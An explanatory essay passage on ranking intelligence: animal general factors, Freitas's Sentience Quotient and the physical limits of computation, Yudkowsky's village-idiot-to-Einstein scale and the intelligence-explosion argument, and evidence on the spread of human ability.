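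Later results are still mixed. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons*, report a general factor in pigeons. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs, but treats it as only a statistical construct until researchers show that it behaves like general intelligence. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, found that three physical tasks shared one component in 36 wild magpies, but a task that required learning from another bird belonged to a separate one.

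### From individuals to species

A general factor within each of two species isn't enough to determine which species is more intelligent. Suppose members of species A average 8 points on a memory task and 3 on a tool task, while members of species B average 4 and 7. Within each species, individuals who do better on one task also do better on the other, so both species have a general factor. But A averages 4 points more on the memory task and B averages 4 points more on the tool task, so which species ranks higher depends on how the tasks are weighted.

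Two traits can even be related in opposite directions within and between species, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. MacLean's group found that species with more varied diets tended to do better on tests of self-control. But among pheasants, individuals with more varied diets tended to do worse on similar tests, according to *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*.

Factor scores may not be comparable across species because they are relative to the group tested. A chimpanzee one standard deviation above the chimpanzee average gets the same score as a mouse one standard deviation above the mouse average. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* cautions that common statistical estimates of ability can't be compared between populations even when both take the same test battery.

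Burkart and colleagues therefore write g for a factor among individuals and G for one among species averages, and ask for separate evidence that each reflects general intelligence. For G, they cite a study of 62 primate species that used reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and foraging for hidden food. One factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation between species and was related to brain size. High scores had evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes, which fits evolution along separate branches better than a single progression.

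A general factor among species could also arise without any general ability. If one species has a specialised skill for finding food, a second has that skill and one for using tools, and a third has both plus a skill for deceiving rivals, the three form a perfect ranking. Burkart and colleagues consider this unlikely for primates, because specialised skills need little brain tissue and so would not explain the relationship with brain size.

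Direct tests have given G less support. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici et al., 2012) analysed the results of 99 apes and monkeys of seven species on 17 tasks and found no general factor, either within or between species. Burkart and colleagues suggest that the species were too similar and the individual scores too noisy to reveal one. Flaim (2020) reviewed human and animal test batteries and recommended designing new ones specifically for comparing species. The case for ranking species by general ability is currently strongest among primates, but we can't use G for primates to rank a raven against a macaque.

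## Freitas's Sentience Quotient

Test batteries can compare only things that can attempt the same tasks, which leaves out plants, most computers and any life on other planets. In the late 1970s Robert Freitas, an American who had trained in physics and psychology and later worked on nanotechnology, devised a measure that instead uses only two physical quantities, the speed at which something processes information and the mass it needs to do so.

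Freitas (1979) introduced the Sentience Quotient (SQ) in *Xenology*, a long manuscript about extraterrestrial life that at first circulated privately. The measure appeared in print in April 1984, when Analog, a magazine of science fiction and science fact, published his article *Xenopsychology*. In it, he speculated about alien emotions and logic, then asked whether a vastly more powerful mind would have anything to say to us.

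### Bits per second per kilogram

Freitas defined SQ as

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

where I is the processing rate in bits per second and M is the mass of the processor in kilograms. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely answers. A 2-kilogram device that processes 2,000 bits per second handles 1,000 bits per second per kilogram, so its SQ is 3. Each further point means ten times as many bits from every kilogram.

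Freitas included the rate because a brain that processes more information in less time can be more intelligent. He divided by mass because signals take less time to cross a lighter brain, and a lighter brain sheds heat more easily. In 1979 he also justified the measure by arguing that organisms that process more information with less energy and material should survive more often. That is a reason to expect efficient brains to evolve, but it doesn't show that efficiency is the same as intelligence.

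For the bottom of the scale, Freitas imagined a single neuron with the mass of the universe (10⁵² kilograms) that takes the age of the universe (10¹⁸ seconds) to process one bit. Dividing its rate of 10⁻¹⁸ bits per second by its mass gives 10⁻⁷⁰, or an SQ of −70.

The top of the scale comes from a limit proposed by H. J. Bremermann of the University of California at Berkeley. A mass m contains energy mc², where c is the speed of light. Bremermann assumed that each bit needs its own distinguishable energy level, and that a measurement lasting T seconds cannot distinguish levels closer together than h/T, where h is Planck's constant. The available energy can then represent mc² ÷ (h/T) bits. Dividing by the T seconds it takes to read them gives a rate of mc²/h. For one kilogram this is 9 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, an SQ of +50.

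Freitas placed several real and hypothetical processors between these extremes.

| Processor | Bits per second | Mass | SQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest imaginable brain | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁵² kg | −70 |
| Most plants | no figure given | no figure given | about −2 |
| Venus flytrap | 1 | 0.01–0.1 kg | about +1 |
| Apple II (a home computer) | no figure given | no figure given | +5 |
| Cray-1 (a supercomputer) | no figure given | no figure given | about +9 |
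| Human neuron | 1,000–3,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ kg | +13 |
| Josephson junction | 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹² kg | +23 |
| Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 1 kg | +50 |

A flytrap snaps shut after an insect touches it twice within a sensitive period of up to 20 seconds, and Freitas took this as a peak rate of 1 bit per second. Other plants score lower because they usually take hours to respond. Josephson junctions are very fast superconducting switches. The figure of +23 is for the switch alone, without the wiring and refrigeration a working computer would need.

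### Emergents and the communication gap

Freitas suspected that minds with much higher SQs would differ from ours in kind. He used the term "emergent" for a new capacity that appears when a system becomes complex enough. For example, a wire across a battery only conducts current and heats up, but with enough added components the circuit becomes a radio, and with even more it becomes a television. He thought consciousness had appeared in a similar way.

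In the 1979 text, Freitas put simple reactivity at SQ 0 and consciousness at 10, then added a new emergent level every ten points. "Communality" at 20 would give a mind the same intimate grasp of a whole society that we have of our own bodies. "Hypersociality" followed at 30, "galacticity" at 40 and "universality" at 50. He admitted that the series was arbitrary and that he had chosen six levels mainly for convenience. He extrapolated the spacing from the one step he thought had occurred on Earth, from reactivity to consciousness.

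Even the emergence of human consciousness fits the scale poorly. Freitas wrote that a given SQ is necessary but not sufficient for the emergent property associated with it, because animals with SQs of about 10 lived ten million years ago, before human consciousness existed. If so, human consciousness appeared without any large change in SQ, and something else, such as how the brain was organised, must have made the difference.

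He also proposed a communication gap, a difference in SQ beyond which two minds can't meaningfully converse. Scientists struggle to communicate with apes and dolphins, which are at most a few points from us. Our communication with plants, which are more than ten points below us, amounts to watering and fertilising them. Freitas concluded that little meaningful communication is possible across a gap of ten points or more. He calculated that if a person reads one book a month, a mind ten points higher would read about 8,000 books a second, and one ten points lower would take 8,000 years to read a single word.

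But SQ doesn't reliably predict who can communicate with whom. By Freitas's figures, honeybees have roughly our SQ, yet we can't converse with them. People did exchange typed messages with the Apple II, whose SQ is eight points below ours. A much faster mind would find conversation with us tedious, but it could still write us a letter and wait for the reply.

### How many bits does a person process?

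Freitas's scale depends mostly on what counts as information processing, and he counted it differently in his two texts. In 1979 he assumed 10 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and multiplied these by 1,000 bits per second to get 10¹⁶ bits per second. He divided this by 10,000, his assumed factor for the brain's redundancy, and then by a body mass of 100 kilograms, which gave an SQ of 10. In 1984 he based the calculation on a single neuron, ignoring redundancy and the rest of the body, which raised the human SQ to 13.

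Freitas's figure for the mass of a neuron, 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms, was too high. Ten billion neurons of that mass would weigh a plausible 1 kilogram, but the 86 billion that researchers have since counted would weigh 8.6 kilograms, over six times as much as a real brain. With 86 billion neurons at 1,000 bits per second each and a brain of 1.35 kilograms, the SQ is 13.8.

One thousand bits per second may also be far too high. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, report that neurons transmit about 2 bits each time they fire. Neurons in the cortex fire a few times a second on average, so each transmits roughly 10 bits per second. If that rate held throughout the brain, a person's SQ would be 11.8.

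Zheng and Meister focused mainly on a much smaller number, the rate at which people express information in their behaviour. A skilled typist copies about ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. They got similar results for tasks that depend less on the fingers. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. Across a dozen activities, the estimates ran from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

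*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. When someone types, their choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press it doesn't. The rate leaves out nearly all activity in the nervous system. The light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and Zheng and Meister regard the gap between this and 10 bits per second as unexplained.

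All these counts give different SQs for the same person:

| What we count | Bits per second | Mass | SQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, 1,000 bits/s per neuron | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 1.35 kg | 13.8 |
| One neuron (Freitas, 1984) | 10³ | 10⁻¹⁰ kg | 13.0 |
| Whole brain, 10 bits/s per neuron | 8.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.35 kg | 11.8 |
| Whole person, less redundancy (Freitas, 1979) | 10¹² | 100 kg | 10.0 |
| Input from the senses | 10⁹ | 1.35 kg | 8.9 |
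| Behaviour | 10 | 1.35 kg | 0.9 |

The highest and lowest rates for the whole brain differ by a factor of 8.6 trillion. Using 50 bits per second instead of 10 for behaviour would raise the lowest Sentience Quotient only to 1.6.

In 1979 Freitas estimated the rate of conscious thought at only 0.1 to 1 bit per second per kilogram, equivalent to an SQ between −1 and 0. He treated this as the small part of the brain's processing that reaches consciousness, and used the much larger total to calculate the SQ.

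However, Freitas rated the Venus flytrap by its behaviour, counting the closing of its trap as one decision, and rated people by the capacity of their neurons. When we count behaviour for both, a person's SQ is 0.9 and the flytrap's is between 1 and 2, depending on its weight. The apparent twelve-point gap between plant and person therefore comes from counting different things. A fairer comparison of capacity would have to include all the chemical signalling in the flytrap's cells, which he didn't estimate.

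### The SQ of an AI computer

In 1984 Freitas wrote that people were "still way ahead of the computers". Whether they still are also depends on how we count bits. NVIDIA makes most of the specialised processors used for AI. Its 2026 data sheet for the DGX B300, a computer containing eight of these processors, lists a peak of 108 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second on 4-bit numbers. The data sheet doesn't give the computer's weight, so we assume 150 kilograms in the following arithmetic.

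If each operation processes 4 bits, the computer handles 4.3 × 10¹⁷ bits per second. Dividing by 150 gives 2.9 × 10¹⁵, an SQ of 15.5. If we instead count the bits that move between the processors and their memory, at most 62 terabytes (about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits) per second, the SQ falls to 12.5.

The machine ranks above the human brain's 13.8 by one count and below it by the other. The assumed weight matters less, since doubling it would lower either figure by only 0.3. Counting only the 4-bit operations that change the final answer would lower the figure much further, but there is no agreed way to identify them.

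### Why a density can't rank minds

SQ is a density: it measures processing per kilogram. Doubling the size of a brain doubles both its processing rate and its mass, so its SQ stays the same, and a single neuron has the same SQ as a brain made entirely of such neurons. Freitas noticed that all animals with neurons, from rotifers (microscopic water animals) to honeybees and people, scored within several points of each other, and he interpreted this as roughly equal efficiency. That is a reasonable reading, but the similar scores also mean that SQ hardly reflects the differences people usually mean when they call one animal more intelligent than another.

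The small differences that remain can rank less intelligent species higher. If each neuron processes 1,000 bits per second, neuron counts and brain masses give a Sentience Quotient of 14.2 for mice, grey parrots and ravens, 13.9 for chimpanzees, and 13.8 for humans and elephants. Mice score higher than people because their brains have more neurons per gram.

We could instead compare total processing rates, without dividing by mass. If every neuron had the same rate, this would rank species by their number of neurons and put elephants ahead of humans. Size can also make up for a low SQ in the total rate. A one-tonne machine with an SQ of 10 processes as many bits per second as a one-kilogram brain with an SQ of 13.

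SQ also doesn't measure what the processing achieves. A computer has the same SQ whether it is proving theorems or repeatedly adding 1 and 1. Counting bits of behaviour doesn't solve this problem. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then chooses among 32 equally likely moves expresses 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second, whether the move is a blunder or wins the game.

The formula also leaves out memory. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper estimate of the brain's storage, based on about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons with roughly 5 bits each. A brain that processed information just as fast but could store almost none of it would have the same SQ.

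Freitas anticipated much of this criticism. He wrote that SQ "delimits maximum potential intellect", and that a badly programmed, badly designed or very small brain could have a high SQ and still be very stupid. He claimed only that a higher SQ should mean better thinking if everything else were equal. But real minds, such as those of a honeybee, a person and a supercomputer, also differ greatly in size, memory and organisation.

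Like EQ, the measure underlying SQ, bits per second per kilogram, is a ratio scale. A difference of three SQ points always means a factor of 1,000 in processing density, provided that we count bits the same way for both processors. Again, we don't know how much intelligence that adds.

### Physicists on Bremermann's limit

Physicists have since rejected Bremermann's reasoning, but the limit that replaced his is almost the same. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that it is a fallacy to think measuring energy to a given accuracy must take a minimum time. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had disproved that interpretation of quantum theory. The correct interpretation limits how fast a system can change. A system whose energy has a spread of ΔE needs at least h/4ΔE seconds to move to a state reliably distinguishable from the first.

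The bound on the spread of energy still allowed almost unlimited speed, because a system can have a very large spread while its average energy remains modest. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, ruled this out by proving that the change also takes at least h/4E seconds, where E is the average energy above the lowest possible level. A system that runs through a long series of different states, as a computer normally does, needs at least about twice as long for each step. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the bounds on spread and average energy into one and showed that no tighter bound is possible.

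Lloyd applied the result to a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass as energy. It could perform at most 4mc²/h, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. If we count one operation as one bit, the top of Freitas's scale rises from 50.1 to 50.7. The limit doesn't depend on the computer's design, because dividing the energy among more components makes each one slower and leaves the total the same.

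Reaching the limit would require extreme conditions. Lloyd's computer would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, with its memory at about 600 million degrees. Even if only one operation in 10 billion went wrong, removing the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd estimated that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, which corresponds to an SQ of +40. Freitas had imagined beings near +50 that think "by manipulating atomic energy levels". On Lloyd's estimate, such beings would reach only about +40, which is still 26 points above the human brain.

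Freitas thought the limit for living brains was much lower. He calculated that a brain as large as ours would have an SQ of about 20 if its neurons were the size of the smallest possible cell, about 40 nanometres across.

The bottom of the scale, −70, is not a physical limit. It will fall as the universe gets older, and something that processes no information has no SQ, because zero has no logarithm. But the span of 120 points does have a physical meaning. Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Multiplying Freitas's mass and age of the universe by 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram gives the same number. The two ends of Freitas's scale therefore represent the same mass over the same time, performing either one operation or as many as physics allows.

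### "Sentience" without feeling

In philosophy and animal welfare, sentience usually means the capacity to have feelings such as pain and pleasure. Freitas used the word for information processing in general. He credited plants with "hormonal sentience" because chemical signals control their growth and movement, and described very intelligent aliens that might have no emotions. An SQ therefore doesn't show whether something can suffer or feel anything else.

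Freitas concluded from his wider theory that beings with a higher emergent had a limited right to exploit those with a lower one and a duty to act as their trustees. He wrote that conscious aliens who reached Earth ten million years ago would have been justified in converting the planet to their own use, within those restrictions. He based these rights on emergents rather than SQ, but his ethics would still give no independent weight to an animal's capacity for pain.

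In a 1999 email discussion, Robert Bradbury suggested that Freitas's SQ was a first step towards explaining what, if anything, it feels like to be a rock, a star or a plant. The economist Robin Hanson replied, in *Re: Sentience Quotient* (1999), that knowing the SQ of every object wouldn't tell us what it feels like to be a rock. He also doubted that anyone could objectively assign a rock a number of bits per second. We can decide which differences matter for a typist because the task is to produce a text, but a rock has no task, so nothing determines which of its atomic movements count as processing and which are noise.

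## Yudkowsky's line from mouse and chimp to Einstein

Yudkowsky drew his scale in lectures about the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to improve its own abilities could rapidly become far more intelligent than any person. He meant it as a scale of intelligence, but it has no numbers. Freitas could compute a Sentience Quotient for almost anything, though he couldn't show how much intelligence went with it.

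### Three ways of drawing the line

One diagram in Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) shows intelligence as it appears in everyday life, with the "village idiot" (the least able ordinary adult) at the left end and Einstein at the right. Yudkowsky calls this view parochial, since people normally deal only with other people. He prefers a line that extends far to the right of Einstein. Mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein are all near its left end, and the last two almost touch.

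The researcher Carl Shulman had noticed that some academics seemed to have a different line in mind when they discussed transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human abilities. Its labels are evenly spaced and run mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman, Einstein. The village idiot is one step from the chimp and four steps from Einstein, who ranks above even the transhuman.

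Yudkowsky and these academics put the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein in the same order and disagree only about the distances between them. Distances have no meaning on an ordinal scale, so if intelligence is ordinal, they have nothing to disagree about.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected to Yudkowsky's line at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of AI smarter than people. He told Yudkowsky, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless, and doesn't report Hofstadter's reasons. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture. At the age of twelve he had read about Jupiter Brains, computers the size of a planet, and he thought the right side of the line belonged to minds like these.

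His other examples of such minds also came from science fiction, and he admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. The examples explain why he drew such a long line, but they aren't evidence that a mind could exist at the far end.

### The comparison in other works

Yudkowsky (2006) had already made the argument in a draft chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He wrote that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. He also distinguished g from general intelligence, by which he meant the ability of humans in all cultures to handle many kinds of task that other species can't. He compared g to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

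This agrees with Jensen's view that g describes only differences between people. But the millimetres are a figure of speech, because nobody had measured the giants.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) discussed what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, the further improvements a mind gains by using its improved abilities to improve itself again. He presented the size of these returns as an open question. Their size matters because it determines whether the total improvement has a limit. Suppose an AI improves by 1 unit, and each unit of improvement lets it find another 0.5. The gains add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds 2 units. If each unit leads to another 0.9, the total approaches 10, and if each leads to 1 or more, the total has no limit. This calculation doesn't depend on the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, so a small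 human range is not enough to predict an intelligence explosion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the comparison to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reports, Bostrom followed Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot and Einstein probably differ less than Einstein and a superintelligence would. (A superintelligence is a system that vastly exceeds human ability in virtually all areas.)

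These versions compare the range of human intelligence with different things. Hardly anyone would deny that the human range is smaller than the gap between an amoeba and a person. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay makes the more contentious claim that it is also much smaller than the gap between a chimpanzee and the village idiot. Bostrom's comparison depends on how intelligent anything could become, so it could be correct even if people differed enormously.

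### The premises

Yudkowsky did not set the argument out formally, but it rests on four premises:

1. All human brains share one design.
2. Two people's brains differ only by small adjustments to that design.
3. A human brain differs much more from a chimpanzee's.
4. Nothing suggests that the ablest people are close to the limit of possible intelligence.

Yudkowsky supports the shared design with an argument from evolutionary biology. Suppose an adaptation has ten necessary parts, each produced by a different gene that half the population has. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, has all ten and benefits, so natural selection does little to spread any one of them. A sexually reproducing species can therefore evolve complicated machinery only if nearly all its members have the parts. Einstein is thus unlikely to have had a complex brain mechanism that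 other people lacked.

The same argument allows people to differ in adjustments to the machinery, which Yudkowsky calls "engine tweaks". It doesn't show that these tweaks have small effects.

Yudkowsky illustrates the shared design by noting that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But chimpanzees have these too, so the larger difference between species must lie in the details. Human brains are much heavier than chimpanzee brains. Two people differ at roughly 1 in every 1,000 letters of DNA, while a person and a chimpanzee differ at about 12 in every 1,000. These figures support the third premise only loosely, since much of the DNA that differs has no known effect on the brain.

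*Plenty of Room Above Us* supports the fourth premise by pointing to accidental limits on human intelligence, such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can pass through the birth canal. Yudkowsky adds that brains evolved for hunting and arguing over meat, and that a person multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper needs full concentration and trillions of synapses. Bostrom lists advantages software has over brains. People can copy it, edit it and give it more memory and processing power.

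The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was less sure that there is much room above human intelligence. In remarks that Brundage quotes, he suggested that intelligence may reach a limit because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. This could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. For example, if a problem requires checking every combination of yes-or-no choices, each added choice doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more choices in the same time. Many real problems have shortcuts, so this argument casts doubt on the fourth premise but does not refute it.

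### What the distances could mean

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) restates Yudkowsky's argument and claims that it holds on any objective measure. Its examples include evolutionary work, neuron counts, brain structure and performance on tasks. On all of these, according to the post, the gap between a mouse and a chimp is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. But these are different measures, and the premises don't support all of them equally. A distance on the line could mean at least four things:

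| Meaning of distance | What the premises show | What the claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between brain designs | The human range is small | An agreed way to measure differences in design |
| Room above humans | There is probably some room | Evidence that better designs or more computing power keep adding intelligence |
| Difference in performance | Very little | Test results on a scale with meaningful distances |
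| Time or effort AI needs to get from one point to the next | Very little | Evidence about how AI improves and where progress gets harder |

The argument is strongest for brain designs, because its premises are mostly about them. It also has some force when applied to how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Lloyd's estimate of how fast ordinary matter could compute implies that minds much faster than ours are physically possible, but if Bengio is right, much of the extra speed would add little intelligence.

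Yudkowsky wrote that a chimp couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot. This is weak evidence about how much their performance differs, since a person who doesn't know the rules of chess can't tell a grandmaster from a beginner either. People's measured performance varies widely on many tasks, but some measures would exaggerate the differences. A scale that counted discoveries of general relativity would put Einstein at 1 and nearly everyone else, along with every chimpanzee, at 0.

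Achievements also depend on more than ability. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky suspects that other brilliant people fall short of Einstein mostly because they fail to choose an important problem, find a new approach and persist for years. Choosing well could itself be part of intelligence, though. Even if he is right, this would put Einstein closer in ability to other physicists without changing his distance from the village idiot.

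The distances between these minds depend heavily on the scale chosen. To explain how fast AI might progress, *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses an invented, illustrative scale with rats at 10, chimps at 30, the village idiot at 60, average people at 100 and Einstein at 200. This puts Einstein roughly where Hofstadter wanted him. The step from chimp to village idiot is 30 points, and the step from village idiot to Einstein is 140. An AI that gained 10 points a year would take 3 years for the lower step and 14 for the upper.

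### Why a short distance can take a long time

Bostrom's account of AI progress shows what is missing from an argument about time. He described the rate at which intelligence grows as

rate = optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. The time to cover a distance is therefore the distance multiplied by recalcitrance and divided by optimization power. Suppose the chimp is 10 units below the village idiot and Einstein is 1 unit above him. If progress is ten times as hard in the upper stretch and effort stays the same, both stretches take equally long. If effort grows as AI systems begin to help with the research, the upper stretch could be quicker. The premises don't settle how either quantity changes.

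In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) explains why similarity between human brains is a poor guide to this difficulty. She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank might be as slow as an inventor's first car. An afternoon's repair could make the rocket car fast, while the inventor's car would need something like two centuries of further engineering. Less able people may likewise have a damaged copy of a good design, for example because of harmful mutations, while an AI at their level may lack the good design altogether.

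Grace's argument shows that we can't infer rapid progress from similar brains, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. A developer might find the missing part of the design just before its AI reaches the level of the village idiot, and the AI might pass Einstein soon afterwards. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated how long AI would take to cross the human range.

### From ape to human in a few million years

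The best evidence for Yudkowsky's position is how quickly human intelligence evolved. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 6 or 7 million years ago, while that of humans and mice lived roughly 90 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, about 260,000 generations separate people from an ape whose brain was probably about as large as a chimpanzee's.

In that time, natural selection produced a species with language and science that has travelled to the Moon. It did so without planning, by preserving helpful random changes. The short time suggests that going from ape to human intelligence did not require a complete redesign. Brain size also grew especially fast in roughly the last 2 million years, with no sign of a barrier just above the apes. Engineers can plan improvements and test them within days, so they might cover a similar distance much faster and then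 continue past the human level.

This evidence doesn't depend on an exact measure of the differences between brains, and it bears directly on how much effort an improvement takes. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had once found such an argument fairly compelling but changed his mind when he looked at the details. He came to think that a sharp cultural shift caused part of the human advance, and that no such shift would occur when developers trained an AI. Yudkowsky answered that AI would have advantages of its own, since developers could run more and more of an AI, while people can't join their brains into a larger one.

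Herrmann's comparison of children and apes supports Ngo's view that culture is important, since the children's main advantage was in learning from others. If people owe their success largely to knowledge accumulated over many generations, the difference between a spacecraft and a stick for catching termites overstates the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. Yudkowsky's reply gives a reason to expect rapid progress in AI that doesn't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees.

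The speed of human evolution is also weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to produce than it first seems. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that observers will always find that intelligent life evolved on their planet, however unlikely it was. If the last steps to human intelligence needed extraordinary luck, only planets that had that luck would have anyone to study the question, and the steps could still have taken only a few million years there.

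### Early objections

When the essay appeared, readers objected that intelligence is not a scalar. Robin Hanson made a related point about Bostrom's book. He regards intelligence as just a name for being better at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. If he is right, an AI could surpass the village idiot at one task years before it did at another, and there would be no single moment when it reached the human level.

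Even brain designs don't fit on a line. If they did, the distance from mouse to human would equal the distance from mouse to chimp plus the distance from chimp to human. But measured by the time since their ancestors separated, mice are 90 million years from both chimps and humans, which are about 7 million years from each other.

Yudkowsky's 2006 draft has a better picture for this purpose, a map of all possible minds. All people fit into a tiny circle inside a small circle that contains all biological life. The map can show that Einstein and the village idiot are close together without ranking one above the other, but this also means it can't show which minds are more intelligent.

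The commenter bob unwin9 accepted that people are nearly equal in some abilities, since almost everyone learns a native language without formal teaching, recognises objects and understands that other people have beliefs and desires. But he thought people differ greatly in deliberate reasoning. In his experience, people who reason well in several fields can do more of it in 30 minutes than someone of average IQ does in a lifetime. He offered no data for this estimate, which is surely exaggerated, but his explanation for large differences is plausible. Good reasoners learn methods that their culture developed over centuries, then practise them for hours every day, so a modest difference in basic ability can grow into a large difference in skill.

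Whether such skills count depends on what the line is for. They hardly affect a comparison of designs, because they don't make Einstein's brain a different kind of brain. But they matter a great deal for predicting when an AI could do a physicist's work, because the AI would need them too.

Finally, small differences in design can have large effects. A single faulty gene can cause severe intellectual disability, although the rest of the brain's design is intact. The evolutionary argument relies on the same principle to explain how a fairly short period of evolution turned an ape into a species that builds spacecraft. If modest changes to a brain can do that, the smaller differences between Einstein's brain and the village idiot's could also matter a great deal. Yudkowsky therefore can't infer that people's abilities are close together from the similarity of their brains.

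## How far apart the least and most able people are

Similar brains can perform very differently, so to measure the human range we have to look at what people can do. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has collected evidence on this in *The range of human intelligence*, which concludes that the human range is wide compared with the range of intelligence below it. It does not estimate how far intelligence could extend above the most able people.

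### From nothing to the best

At nearly every mental task, some people fail completely. A person in a coma fails at everything, and AI Impacts has the impression that such people are not isolated cases. Even at recognising a cat, some people do only slightly better, and others fill the range from there up to the best. If the human range starts at zero, no animal can be below it. But this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because the village idiot on his scale is an ordinary adult. AI Impacts therefore puts more weight on the gap between mediocre and outstanding performance.

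Programmers are said to differ tenfold in productivity, though AI Impacts notes that this is disputed. A ratio between the best and worst in a small group can depend on a single person. If eleven programmers each fix a fault in two hours and a twelfth takes twenty, the best is ten times as fast as the worst but no faster than the typical programmer.

The Putnam competition sets university students 12 very hard mathematics problems, worth 10 points each. In the year AI Impacts looked at, a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100. These students had chosen to enter, so most were probably well above average at mathematics. But a score of 0 doesn't mean no mathematical ability. If the organisers added ten easy problems that every entrant could solve, the lowest and highest of these scores would become 100 and 200, and the ratio between them would fall from infinity to two.

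Physical measurements avoid this problem because they have a true zero. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, and AI Impacts takes such figures as weak evidence that mental performance also varies widely. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), David Wechsler considered similar differences narrow. He compared roughly the best and worst in a thousand on traits with a true zero, and found that the higher value was usually only two or three times the lower.

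### Shockley's multiplied factors

Wechsler's small ratios and the tenfold gaps in skilled work may be compatible. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley published statistics on the papers and patents of researchers in large laboratories. According to AI Impacts, the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical case from Shockley's data, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the papers.

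An ecologist's essay, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, sets out Shockley's explanation. To publish a paper, a researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write adequately, make use of criticism, submit the paper and persist in making changes. If a researcher has a certain chance of succeeding at each step, their rate of publication is proportional to the product of the eight chances. Someone 50 per cent better than average at every step will publish about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average researcher, and someone hopeless at one step will publish almost nothing.

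Multiplication also explains why the distribution of output is skewed. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. So the logarithm of output is roughly bell-shaped, which gives output itself many low values and a long tail of high ones.

Small differences on each of the eight hurdles can multiply into large differences in output. If one standard deviation on a hurdle multiplies a researcher's chance of clearing it by 1.3, researchers two standard deviations above average on that hurdle are 2.9 times as likely to clear it as those two standard deviations below. If the hurdles also vary independently, one standard deviation in output is a factor of 1.3 raised to the power √8, or 2.1. Researchers two standard deviations above average in output would then publish about 19 times as much as those two below.

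Readers of the essay offered another explanation, that early success leads to more success. A researcher who publishes early gets grants, students and collaborators, which help produce the next papers. Two equally able people could therefore publish very different numbers of papers if one was luckier at the start. Both explanations can be true, and paper counts alone can't distinguish between them.

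How far apart people seem also depends on what is measured. Shockley noticed that the best researcher in a laboratory might produce ten times as much as the average one but earn only 50 to 100 per cent more.

### Star performers

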